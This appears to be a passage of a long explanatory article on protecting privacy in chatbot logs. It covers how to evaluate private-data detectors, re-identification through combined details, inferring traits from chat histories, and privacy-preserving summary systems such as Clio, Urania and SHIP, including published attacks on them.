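A good rewrite of Maria's message might be "Rewrite an email to a relative whose biopsy was positive and who starts chemotherapy on Monday. Keep sentences short." This would tell the remote model about the illness, so it could choose a suitable tone, without revealing who is ill. Replacing the health facts with placeholders would hide the illness and weaken the email. To answer Maria's question about the script, the model needs the code and the error message, which she hasn't given, but not the key.

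Rewriting can also add sensitive details that the original doesn't support, as about 7% of the trained model's rewrites did. One rewrite turned a question about a child who suddenly stopped running into a question about a child playing with a pet Chihuahua. A similar invented detail about Daniel's treatment could end up in the email Maria sends him. Software on her phone could catch some of these errors by checking that every name, number and medical term in the rewrite also appears in her message.

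## Checking that the screening works

The people who run a detector can't tell from its output which private details it missed. To find out, they need a test set, which is a sample of conversations where people have marked the private details by hand. They can then count how many of those details the detector also marked, and how often it marked something harmless.

### Why rare information is hard to screen for

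The *false-alarm rate* is the share of conversations with nothing private in them that the detector flags anyway. Suppose a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate screens 100,000 conversations, 8,000 of which contain private data. It flags 7,600 of those and misses 400. It also wrongly flags 4,600 of the other 92,000, so only 62% of its 12,200 flags are correct.

If the same detector looks for something that appears in one conversation in 1,000, nearly all of its flags are wrong:

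| | 8 in 100 contain it | 1 in 1,000 contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that contain it | 8,000 | 100 |
| Found | 7,600 | 95 |
| Missed | 400 | 5 |
| False alarms | 4,600 | 4,995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 1.9% |

At one minute per conversation, reviewers would spend about 85 hours checking the flags in the last column to find 95 real cases. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the limit Hsu and Berlin set for each kind of identifier, there would be about 100 false alarms and roughly half the flags would be correct.

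Precision therefore depends on both the detector and the mix of conversations. In a test set where half the conversations contain private data, this detector would have 95% precision. Accuracy, the share of all conversations that a detector judges correctly, is even less informative. If 8% of conversations contain private data, a detector that never flags anything is 92% accurate. Recall and the false-alarm rate vary less between collections, as long as the conversations are about equally hard to judge.

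### Drawing the sample

A random sample of the team's own log shows how common private data is, which the team needs for the calculation above, but random sampling doesn't work well for rare items. Mollaeefar and colleagues recorded 250 disclosures of passwords, keys and tokens in about 100,000 conversations. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 conversations to collect 100 examples.

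Reviewers can read fewer conversations by sampling the flagged and unflagged ones separately. Suppose they read 500 of the 12,200 conversations that the detector flagged in the first example, and 1,000 of the 87,800 that it didn't. They find private data in 310 of the flagged ones, which implies about 7,560 correct flags in the whole log, and in five of the unflagged ones, which implies about 440 misses. The estimated recall is 7,560 out of 8,000, or 94.5%.

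Because five is such a small number, the true recall could be anywhere from about 88% to 98%. Reading another 1,000 unflagged conversations would narrow that range far more than reading another 1,000 flagged ones. Teams are often tempted to skip the unflagged sample because it is dull to read, but they can't calculate recall without it. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* includes recall among the metrics for scanning a dataset before training.

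To test how well a detector finds the rarest and most harmful items, a team can plant invented passwords or diagnoses in copies of real conversations and count how many it finds. A detector that finds all 300 planted passwords probably misses fewer than one in 100. This estimate applies only to passwords like the planted ones, so the team should include some with odd formats and no nearby text identifying them as passwords.

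The sample should also cover many users so that a few heavy users don't dominate it. All of a person's conversations should go into either the test set or the data used to build the detector, as Chen and colleagues did with their invented users. A team should not adjust its detector on the conversations it reports results for. When Hsu and Berlin tested how precisely detectors marked spans, they chose each detector's thresholds on 20% of the test data and calculated the scores on the other 80%.

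### Do the people who label agree?

At least two people should label each conversation independently, using the same written standard. Labelling exposes users' private information to the people doing it, so their number should stay small. Mollaeefar and colleagues read only 200 conversations by hand and plan to delete the whole collection after publication. This protects the users, but nobody else will be able to repeat the check.

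The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations on which two people gave the same answer, but it is misleading when private data is rare. If two people each flagged 8% of conversations at random, they would agree on 85% of them, because both would usually answer "no". Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

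kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's version handles more than two people by averaging over all pairs.

*Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar and colleagues, reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.799 for three privacy experts who checked 200 conversations. They agreed unanimously on 170 and split two to one on the other 30. A unanimous conversation counts as full agreement, and a split one counts as a third because only one of the three pairs of experts agrees. Observed agreement is therefore (170 + 10) ÷ 200, or 90%. About half the conversations contained private data, so chance agreement was about 50%, and kappa was (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.80.

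This figure overstates how consistent the experts were. Two of them had already settled their 21 disagreements together, so they agreed on all 200 conversations, which raised the average. The third expert, who worked alone, differed from them on 30 conversations, or 15%, which gives a kappa of about 0.70. The third expert also had no influence on whether a conversation counted as private, since the other two always formed the majority.

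The language model matched the experts' verdict on 155 of the 200 conversations, which is the reported accuracy of 77.5%. The same formula gives it a kappa of about 0.55, below the third expert's 0.70. The model disagreed with the verdict on 22.5% of conversations, one and a half times the third expert's 15%. Mollaeefar and colleagues say that it disagreed about twice as often as people did, but they compare it with a 10% average that includes the two experts who had already settled their differences.

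The sample is also small. The model's 69% recall is based on only 100 conversations with private data, so its true recall on conversations like these could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. The check gives almost no evidence of how well the model detects credentials, which it marked once and the experts marked fewer than three times on average.

Kappa suits yes-or-no questions about a whole conversation. It doesn't fit marked passages well, because there is no natural count of the passages that both people correctly left unmarked. A common substitute is to treat one person's marks as correct and calculate the other's F1. If two careful readers reach an F1 of only 80% against each other, a detector's score of 85% against one of them probably reflects that reader's habits.

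### Labels that language models drafted

Labelling from scratch is slow, so many teams have a language model draft the labels and then have people correct them. Chen and colleagues did this for both of their test sets, with two models and six annotators.

Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.08% after the human check, which is the share of listed items that were right in every field. But the annotators also corrected each error they found, so it is not clear what the remaining 2% are. The figure may instead be the share of drafted labels that the annotators accepted. Either way, it doesn't show how many private details both models missed, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many the annotators added.

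Missing labels can make a detector's score too low or too high. If the detector correctly flags a detail that the labels omit, the test counts it as a false positive, which lowers precision. The score can be too high when the detector misses the same details as the labels. For example, if the drafting models followed the MemPrivacy prompt and left disclosures of sexual orientation unmarked, the test would not penalise a detector for missing them.

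Chen and colleagues also had three other language models judge the detectors' output. The judges gave the largest MemPrivacy model 84% to 85%, close to its F1 score, and ranked it first. This supports the scoring formula but is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because Chen and colleagues don't explain whether the judges worked from them.

A few people should label some conversations without seeing the draft. Comparing their labels with the corrected draft shows roughly how much the drafting models missed.

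### What an F1 score contains

The F1 scores that Chen and colleagues report come from two test sets that differ a great deal:

| | MemPrivacy-Bench, test part | PersonaMem-v2 sample |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 | 20 |
| Messages | 12,674 | 5,041 |
| Messages with something to mark | 81% | 22% |
| Private items | 29,967 | 2,378 |
| Items per user | 749 | 119 |
| PL2 items | 10,560 | 1,803 |
| PL3 items | 14,562 | 553 |
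| PL4 items | 4,845 | 22 |

For each item, the scorer averages its marks for text, level and type. The text mark is 1 for an exact match. For most types, a partial match earns credit according to how much the two passages overlap, but a password gets 0 unless it matches exactly. The level mark is 1 or 0.

Averaging these parts can hide the difference between a harmless error and a serious one. In Maria's message, the correct span is "starts chemotherapy on Monday". Suppose one detector marks only "chemotherapy" and another marks only "Monday", both with the right level and type. Each marks one of the four words, so the text part is 0.4 and the overall score is (0.4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.8. But the second detector leaves "starts chemotherapy" in the log. Similarly, a detector that marks half a password could score (0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67, if the scorer pairs its mark with the correct span. A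 detector that marks the whole password but grades it PL3 could get the same score, although a system that hides everything from PL2 up would remove the password completely.

Another problem is how to score messages with nothing to mark, which make up 78.5% of the PersonaMem-v2 sample. Chen and colleagues don't state how they score a detector that correctly marks nothing in such a message, but their results suggest that it gets full credit.

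The largest model's F1 on MemPrivacy-Bench (85.97%) is lower than both its precision (86.86%) and its recall (87.15%), which suggests that the scorer calculated all three for each message and then averaged them. F1 always lies between precision and recall when all three come from the same totals, but averaging over messages can put it below both. For example, if one message has 100% precision and 50% recall, and another has the reverse, average precision and average recall are both 75%, but average F1 is 67%.

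The second clue comes from the smallest untrained model, Qwen3-0.6B. Its recall was 42% on MemPrivacy-Bench but only 13% on PersonaMem-v2, where most other models did better. False alarms can lower recall if each message is scored separately and a model gets zero for marking something in a message with nothing to mark, but not if the scorer counts only the items that needed a mark.

If this reading is right, a detector that never marked anything would score about 78.5% on PersonaMem-v2 and 19% on MemPrivacy-Bench. OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 85.3% on PersonaMem-v2, only about seven points higher. If neither it nor the largest MemPrivacy model raised any false alarms on messages with nothing to mark, Privacy Filter would have averaged about 32% on the remaining messages and the MemPrivacy model about 74%. That is a gap of more than 40 points, compared with nine in the published scores.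 Chen and colleagues have released their code, so a team that wants to rely on these scores can check this reading by running the code on a detector that returns an empty list for every message.

### Finding passages is not the same as preventing leaks

Chen and colleagues define privacy leakage as the probability that an attacker can recover at least one private item from the screened message, the server's reply and the stored notes. However, they assess it by measuring how well the detector extracts private passages, and they do not report testing an attack. The two measures can differ widely, because a single recoverable item counts as a leak under their definition.

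Suppose a detector misses one item in 100, independently. An average user in the PersonaMem-v2 sample has 119 private items, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 70%. For the average MemPrivacy-Bench user, with 749 items, the chance is over 99.9%. An F1 score falls when a detector misses an item, but also when it marks harmless text or picks the wrong type, and neither of those mistakes exposes anything by itself. *How do we measure privacy in text?* (Ren, 2025) surveys the metrics for anonymised text. Researchers test whether identifiers are removed, but also other aims, such as stopping someone from inferring facts about a person or reconstructing the original text.

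Counting by mention can also make protection look better than it is. If Daniel's name appears ten times in a conversation and the detector marks nine, recall is 90%, but anyone can still read his name. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) counts an item as protected only if every mention of it is masked. A team that publishes logs should use this stricter count. The benchmark also calculates recall separately for direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers.

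### Why generated conversations and real logs give different results

Generated conversations expose nobody's real secrets. The tester also knows in advance what private details they should contain, and can include rare items as often as the test requires. Each invented user in MemPrivacy-Bench has a profile with about 50 types of private information. Chen and colleagues generated conversations that reveal these details in 23 kinds of situation, including polishing drafts, technical support and emotional conversations.

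Text generated from such a list tends to contain frequent private details from known categories. Real logs include long stretches of code, fiction and homework that contain no private data, though much of it looks as if it does. They also include typing errors, half-finished messages and disclosures missing from the list. A high score on generated text therefore mainly shows that the detector recognises the expected details. It gives little idea of the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic.

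Synthetic text can also contain sentences that no person would write. Hsu and Berlin give a translated example from the AI4Privacy collection in which someone asks for "a copy of your $2469568" to complete a registration. The number seems to be where the name of a document should be. For five kinds of identifier in that collection, between 59% and 86% of the examples marked positive by either set of labels were marked only by the original set. A word naming the kind of identifier, such as "passport", appeared in 0.24% of the examples marked only by the original set, compared with 54% of those marked by both.

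Measured recall depends heavily on the labels. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of the social security numbers when scored against their own labels and 24% against the original ones, though the text and the detector's output were the same. A recall figure means little unless the reader knows which passages the labels count as private.

Hsu and Berlin measured false alarms on ordinary conversations from WildChat. These had no suitable labels, so GPT-5 Mini labelled them using the same definitions it had applied to the training data. This test is much closer to real use than a purely synthetic one, but it favours Hsu and Berlin's own detector, which had learned to reproduce GPT-5 Mini's labels. A rival detector that defined bank routing codes differently would get more false alarms, and would then need a stricter threshold, which would lower its recall.

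A sensible compromise is to measure recall on rare kinds of information with generated conversations, and everything else with a labelled sample of the team's own logs.

### Scores for each level, language and person

An average can hide poor detection for one group of people or one kind of information. The PersonaMem-v2 sample contains only 22 PL4 items, so a detector could miss every password and key and lose less than one percentage point of recall over all items. Even finding all 22 would prove little, since a detector that misses one credential in eight would still find them all about 5% of the time. MemPrivacy-Bench has 4,845 PL4 items, enough for a useful separate score, but Chen and colleagues report only the combined figure.

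Language matters just as much. On AI4Privacy, Hsu and Berlin's detector found every card, social security and tax number that both sets of labels marked in English and Dutch, and at least 97% in German, Spanish, French and Italian, but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu. Its average over the eight languages is 90%, which would mislead a team whose users mostly write in Hindi. NVIDIA's GLiNER model found only 41% in Hindi, 51% in Telugu and 66% in English. Chen and colleagues give no scores by language, although half of MemPrivacy-Bench is in Chinese.

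The test should also report results separately for the user's own information and for other people's. A detector could do well on names that follow "I'm" but badly on information about relatives, clients and patients. Reviewers can record whose information each item is when they label it, or mark it "unclear". The test should report results for names separately too, because the tests with AmBench showed that detectors miss unusual names more often.

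Each group that is scored separately needs enough test items to give a reliable result. With only ten third-party diagnoses in the test set, one extra miss lowers recall by ten percentage points. A team that can't collect more should publish the counts and leave out the percentage.

The kinds of errors a detector makes matter, as well as how many. Hsu and Berlin found that rival detectors often detected an identifier but put it in the wrong category. One labelled a German card number a tax number, and another labelled it a phone number. If a company blocks messages with card numbers but only logs those with phone numbers, the second mistake lets the card number through.

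### Weighing mistakes by the harm they do

Ordinary recall counts every missed item equally. Suppose a test set contains 90 job titles and 10 passwords, and two detectors give these results:

| | Job titles found | Passwords found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95% |
| Detector B | 72 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 82% |

Detector A has the higher recall, but it leaves five working passwords in the log, and anyone who reads them could enter the accounts the same day. Detector B leaves 18 job titles, most of which describe thousands of people. The titles could still help identify someone when combined with other details, but few people would prefer Detector A's result.

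A team can make this judgment explicit by giving each kind of miss a weight. If a missed job title counts as 1 and a missed password as 50, detector A's misses total 250 and detector B's total 18. The 50 is arbitrary, and a team could choose weights that favour the detector it already likes, so it helps to find the weight at which the ranking changes. Detector B is better whenever a missed password counts for more than 3.6 missed job titles, so the exact weight hardly matters here. When two detectors are closer, the team should publish the weights along with the unweighted counts.

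The levels are a starting point for the weights, but they reflect urgency better than lasting harm. So a team that publishes logs might weight a missed diagnosis as heavily as a missed password, or more heavily. False alarms need a weight too, especially if the team permanently deletes flagged text or reviewers have to read each flag.

For the most serious items, the best report is often a list of what the detector missed. If it missed four credentials, a reader learns more from a description of each one (a password spelled out in words, a key with a new format) than from a recall of 96%. The team can also use the descriptions to decide which rule to write next.

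### What a credible evaluation reports

- Where the conversations came from, how the team chose them, how many users they cover, and what share contain private information.
- The written labelling rules, how many people labelled independently, and how well they agreed before they discussed their differences.
- The numbers of correct marks, misses and false alarms, with the range of error that a sample of that size allows.
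- The false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, and the precision it implies at the rate of private information in the log the team will actually screen.
- Separate results for each level and language, and for users and third parties, with the number of items behind each.
- How the scorer treats partial matches and messages with nothing to find, and what a detector that marks nothing would score.
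- A description of every missed item at the highest level.
- The results of any attempt to recover private information from the screened text.

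## What still identifies people after names and numbers are removed

Suppose a team removes the names and the key from Maria's message but leaves "my brother" and "starts chemotherapy on Monday". If 0.2% of people in a town of 200,000 start chemotherapy each year, that is 400 people, or one or two per working day. Anyone at the hospital who knew the town and the date of the message could probably work out that it was about Daniel.

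### How harmless details combine

Imagine another user who mentions, in separate conversations, that she lives in a town of 200,000, works as a nurse and is pregnant. If 1% of the town's people are nurses and 1% are pregnant, the expected number of people who fit all three details is:

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 20

If she later adds that she grew up in Portugal, as one resident in 200 did, the expected number of matches falls to 0.1. Assuming matches occur at random, the chance that she is the only person in the town who fits the description is about e^−n, where n is the expected number. With n = 0.1, that chance is about 90%.

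The calculation assumes that the traits are independent, so that nurses are as likely to be pregnant as anyone else. But most nurses are women of working age. If 3% of nurses are pregnant, 60 people fit the first three details rather than 20, and the estimate overstated the risk of identification.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the town has 1,000 roofers. Multiplying by 1% gives ten pregnant roofers, which looks fairly safe. But if only 20 roofers are women and 3% of those are pregnant, the expected number is 0.6. Multiplying by the share of roofers who are pregnant would fix this, but few published statistics are that detailed.

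### Estimating the risk as a number

Li and colleagues automate this calculation. Their aim is to estimate k, the number of people who fit a description, from the text alone. They adapted an earlier method called BRANCH, which works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the personal disclosures in the text.
2. It puts them in order and decides which ones depend on which.
3. GPT-5-mini estimates a starting population, then the share of people with each further trait, given the earlier ones where they matter. If it lacks the information for a starting population, the software uses 400 million, a figure for all English speakers.
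4. The software multiplies the estimates together.

One way to score how closely a text identifies someone is log₂(k) ÷ log₂(400 million), where k is the number of people the text fits. The score is 0 if the text fits one person and 1 if it fits all 400 million. A text that fits 1,000 people scores 0.35, and one that fits 100,000 scores 0.58.

The researchers used the score to improve a system in which a small local model rewrites a request before a stronger remote model sees it. They tuned the rewriting prompts on their 166 messages containing self-disclosures and tested them on separate WildChat messages. The tuning rewarded useful answers and a high k, but did not penalise leaks of listed identifiers. The best result came from a three-billion-parameter Llama model, whose leaks of listed identifiers fell from 29% to 11% while answer quality rose from 54 to 67 out of 100. But leaks increased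 for four of the six local models.

Tuning barely changed the k score, which went from 94.7 to 95.5 out of 100 for the best model. A score of 95 corresponds to about 150 million people. Li and colleagues suggest that many rewrites contained either no disclosures or none that the estimator could look up, so it defaulted to the full 400 million. This is risky because public statistics are least likely to cover rare illnesses and tiny workplaces, so a message about one could score as safe as a message that reveals nothing. A team that uses the method should have a person review such cases instead.

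There is little evidence that the estimates are accurate. Texts with more listed identifiers tended to get a lower k (correlation −0.40), but the method would produce that pattern even if its numbers were badly wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the estimates against real population figures. They say the method often underestimates k because of the independence assumption, which they regard as an error on the safe side, but the roofers example shows that it can also overestimate k. For now, the score is better suited to ranking messages for review than to proving that one is anonymous.

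### What a model can infer from a long history

Zaman and Garimella tested how much a chat history reveals about someone after their statements about themselves are removed. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1,242,109 donated ChatGPT messages from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. It was spread throughout people's histories, with an average of 52% of a person's flagged messages in the first half.

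For the inference test, Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, removed every message in which it found users stating their own age, gender, family role, religion or background. The researchers also dropped people with ten messages or fewer, which left 1,057. The same model then read the rest of each history and guessed the person's country, gender and age bracket. The researchers compared its guesses against two baselines, one that always guessed the most common answer and a conventional classifier that used measurable features of the history. In the table, weighted F1 is the average F1 across the groups, with larger groups counting for more. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' results for each group.

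| Trait | Model was right | Commonest answer was right | Weighted F1, model | Weighted F1, classifier | Weighted F1, commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 76% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age, in four brackets | 52% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The model was much better than the baselines only at identifying country, and clues left in the histories may partly explain that result. The paper says that named entities, such as places and organisations, were removed from the histories. According to its methods section, though, the named-entity software only counted disclosures, and the filter looked only for statements about oneself, so a question about bus times in Lagos could have stayed in. Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese also gave the model an obvious clue.

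The model's accuracy varied by group. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it assumed that people asking technical questions were men. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the four, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases, citing fluent English or technical skill. People who fit the model's stereotypes lose their privacy, and others may be given a false profile that they can't see or correct.

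For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers ran the same test on Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing. The table sets the weighted F1 score for ChatGPT beside the best score from the other three sources:

| Trait | ChatGPT | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 (Google searches) |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 (Google searches) |
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.49 (YouTube searches) |
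| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 (Google searches) |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 (Google searches) |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.83 (YouTube searches) |

Chats were the best source for predicting age, education and voting, and searches were best for the other three traits. YouTube viewing was the weakest source for every trait except religion. The gender scores are less impressive than they look because 174 of the 212 people were men, so always guessing "man" would score about 0.74. With so few people, differences of a few hundredths mean little. Chat histories seem to be about as revealing as search histories, which advertisers have mined for two decades.

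### Releasing summaries instead of conversations

One way to avoid these problems is never to release conversations at all. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use sorted messages into fixed categories and published only totals covering at least 100 users. Anthropic's Clio lets the categories emerge from the data. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how the original version worked:

1. A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private information.
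2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. It discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model grades each description for privacy and removes those that fail.

Maria's conversation might end up in a group called "Rewrite emails about family health news", which says nothing about Daniel. The first step is fallible, as the leaks of unusual names showed, so the later ones have to catch what it misses. The final audit uses this scale, where 3 is the lowest acceptable grade:

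| Grade | Who could be identified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a small group | Advice on the user's own CV |
| 2 | A particular organisation or community | A jingle for a start-up, with its name |
| 3 | Several thousand people | An invitation to visit the user in Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside café |
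| 5 | Nobody | The difference between two Python data types |

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on 5,000 conversations. It gave a grade of 1 or 2 to about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the individual summaries. Nearly all the group descriptions got a 5, and none got less than 4. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions. However, the researchers made the bad examples in that test by inserting invented private details, such as names and addresses, into clean descriptions. The test therefore shows that the auditor can spot an obvious identifier, but is weaker evidence that it can spot harmless-looking details that identify someone in combination.

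Tamkin and colleagues relied on several imperfect layers of protection, reasoning that a leak would have to get through all of them. They did not offer a mathematical guarantee, because one is difficult to apply to free-form descriptions.

### What an attacker could still extract

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested that reasoning on a local copy of Clio. The attacker already knows a few facts about the target and adds conversations to the pool, written to be grouped with the target's and to influence the group's description. The targets were 100 invented users who had discussed an illness, and their conversations were mixed with 1,000 from WildChat.

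The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. A language model given only those facts guessed the illness correctly for 22% of targets. When the attacker also had Clio's output and Claude models ran the system, the best attack was right for 39% of targets. A more cautious version, which answered only when it found a clear match, named an illness for 17 targets and was right every time. When a Qwen model ran the system, the cautious version answered for 65 targets and was right for 98% of them.

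The researchers had the auditor grade 163 descriptions from which they had extracted an illness, and it rated none as a privacy violation. It gave more than half of them a 5, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common information. The auditor missed combinations of ordinary details in much the same way that lists of identifiers do.

Larger pools made the attack much harder. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the cautious version succeeded for only 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. It was still right every time it answered. In *Research highlight*, a post on a privacy researcher's blog, Ted points out that these were laboratory conditions and that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because Anthropic wasn't sharing its output publicly.

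In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies on it, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only aggregated results, which Anthropic also published. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a two-week privacy audit by a team at Imperial College London. The team could not identify any user, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because its description repeated distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and change how it generates descriptions.

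The auditors worked from the published results, so they did not test planted conversations. Anthropic considers that attack possible but impractical because it publishes a sample's dates only after the study, and planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling and then pass automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send AI services large volumes of automated traffic.

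Sampling is the strongest part of Anthropic's answer. If a study drew one conversation in 1,000, any particular conversation would have a 0.1% chance of being in it, however many others an attacker planted. That protects someone who mentioned an illness once much better than someone who has discussed it every day for a year. An attacker who didn't care whose illness they exposed would also have better odds than one with a single target.

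Anthropic's test for a privacy breach also depends on sensitivity. Narrowing a group to twenty real people matters much less if they all like swimming than if they all want advice on ending a relationship. Clio's audit scale measures only how identifiable people are.

### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what a system publishes. The system adds random noise so that any output is almost as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. Adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure.

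If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Maria's conversation is in the data, results published with ε = 1 can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. With ε = 5, the limit is 60%, and with ε = 17 it is so close to 100% that the guarantee gives almost no protection. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a system like Clio with this guarantee. It adds noise when it forms the groups and when it counts their members. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the descriptions sees only the most frequent keywords, so an unusual sentence in one conversation can't reach it.

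The researchers ran the system on a public collection of a million chats and measured how many topics from a Clio-like system without the guarantee also appeared in its output. In this table, ε is the total for all the noisy steps:

| Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping systematically drops some kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which from their test. Rare uses are the most likely to disappear, and they are often what a safety team or a medical researcher is looking for. A language model preferred Urania's descriptions to the unprotected ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but both kinds scored poorly, averaging under 1.4 out of 5 when it rated them separately.

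Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. At ε = 25, which guarantees little privacy in theory, the cautious attack was right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, it was right 58% to 100% of the time.

A newer design loses less detail if analysts know their questions in advance. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of questions and has a model work out which attributes are needed to answer them. Other models build a tree of categories for each attribute and sort every conversation into it. The system keeps a category found in the data only if its count is high enough after random noise is added, and a model that sees no conversations proposes others that may be missing. The system then publishes a table of artificial rows that roughly preserves how the attributes occur together, without any row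 describing a real conversation.

An AI agent then answered factual questions about WildChat using only each system's output. At ε = 1, it got 63% right with SHIP's table, 45% with the best rival's and 6% with Urania's. The comparison favors SHIP because the researchers designed it for this kind of question and their reference answers use three-level categories like SHIP's. Weakening the privacy guarantee did not improve SHIP's accuracy, which was 53% at ε = 5 and 59% at ε = 10, so much of the remaining error must come from something other than the noise. SHIP also failed to recover long sequences of topics within a conversation, because each full sequence was too rare to meet the threshold.

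Both guarantees apply per conversation, not per person. If Maria has ten conversations in the data, the limit for all of them together is ten times ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that she was in the data could in principle become more than 99% sure. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

### When PL1 details add up

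The MemPrivacy levels have the same limitation because they grade single passages. Suppose that over a year someone mentions singing in a choir, eating no meat and keeping bees. All three are PL1, so they stay in the log. If 0.5% of people sing in a choir, 5% are vegetarian and 1% keep bees, the expected number of matches in a town of 200,000 is 0.5. Removing the town's name raises the figure to 125 in a country of 50 million, but two more habits, each shared by one person in 20, reduce it to about 0.3. Someone who reads the log and follows this person on social media may already know all five habits.

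It makes more sense to grade the collection as well as the passages than to move every habit up to PL2, since an assistant needs preferences to be useful and most habits in most logs identify nobody. Before releasing a set of histories, a team can list everything each person's conversations reveal, including PL1 items, and estimate how many people fit the description. It can also repeat Zaman and Garimella's test by having a model guess traits from the cleaned text and comparing the guesses with a simple baseline.

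If a history reveals too much, the team can give each conversation a new random label, which makes it harder to link one person's chats. Researchers can then no longer study how people change over time. Among the people whom Zaman and Garimella's model got right, it typically needed 70% of a history to settle on an age, but only the first 5% for gender or country, so splitting histories would hide age better than the other two. For histories that have to stay whole, they recommend controlled access and agreements that forbid re-identifying or profiling users.
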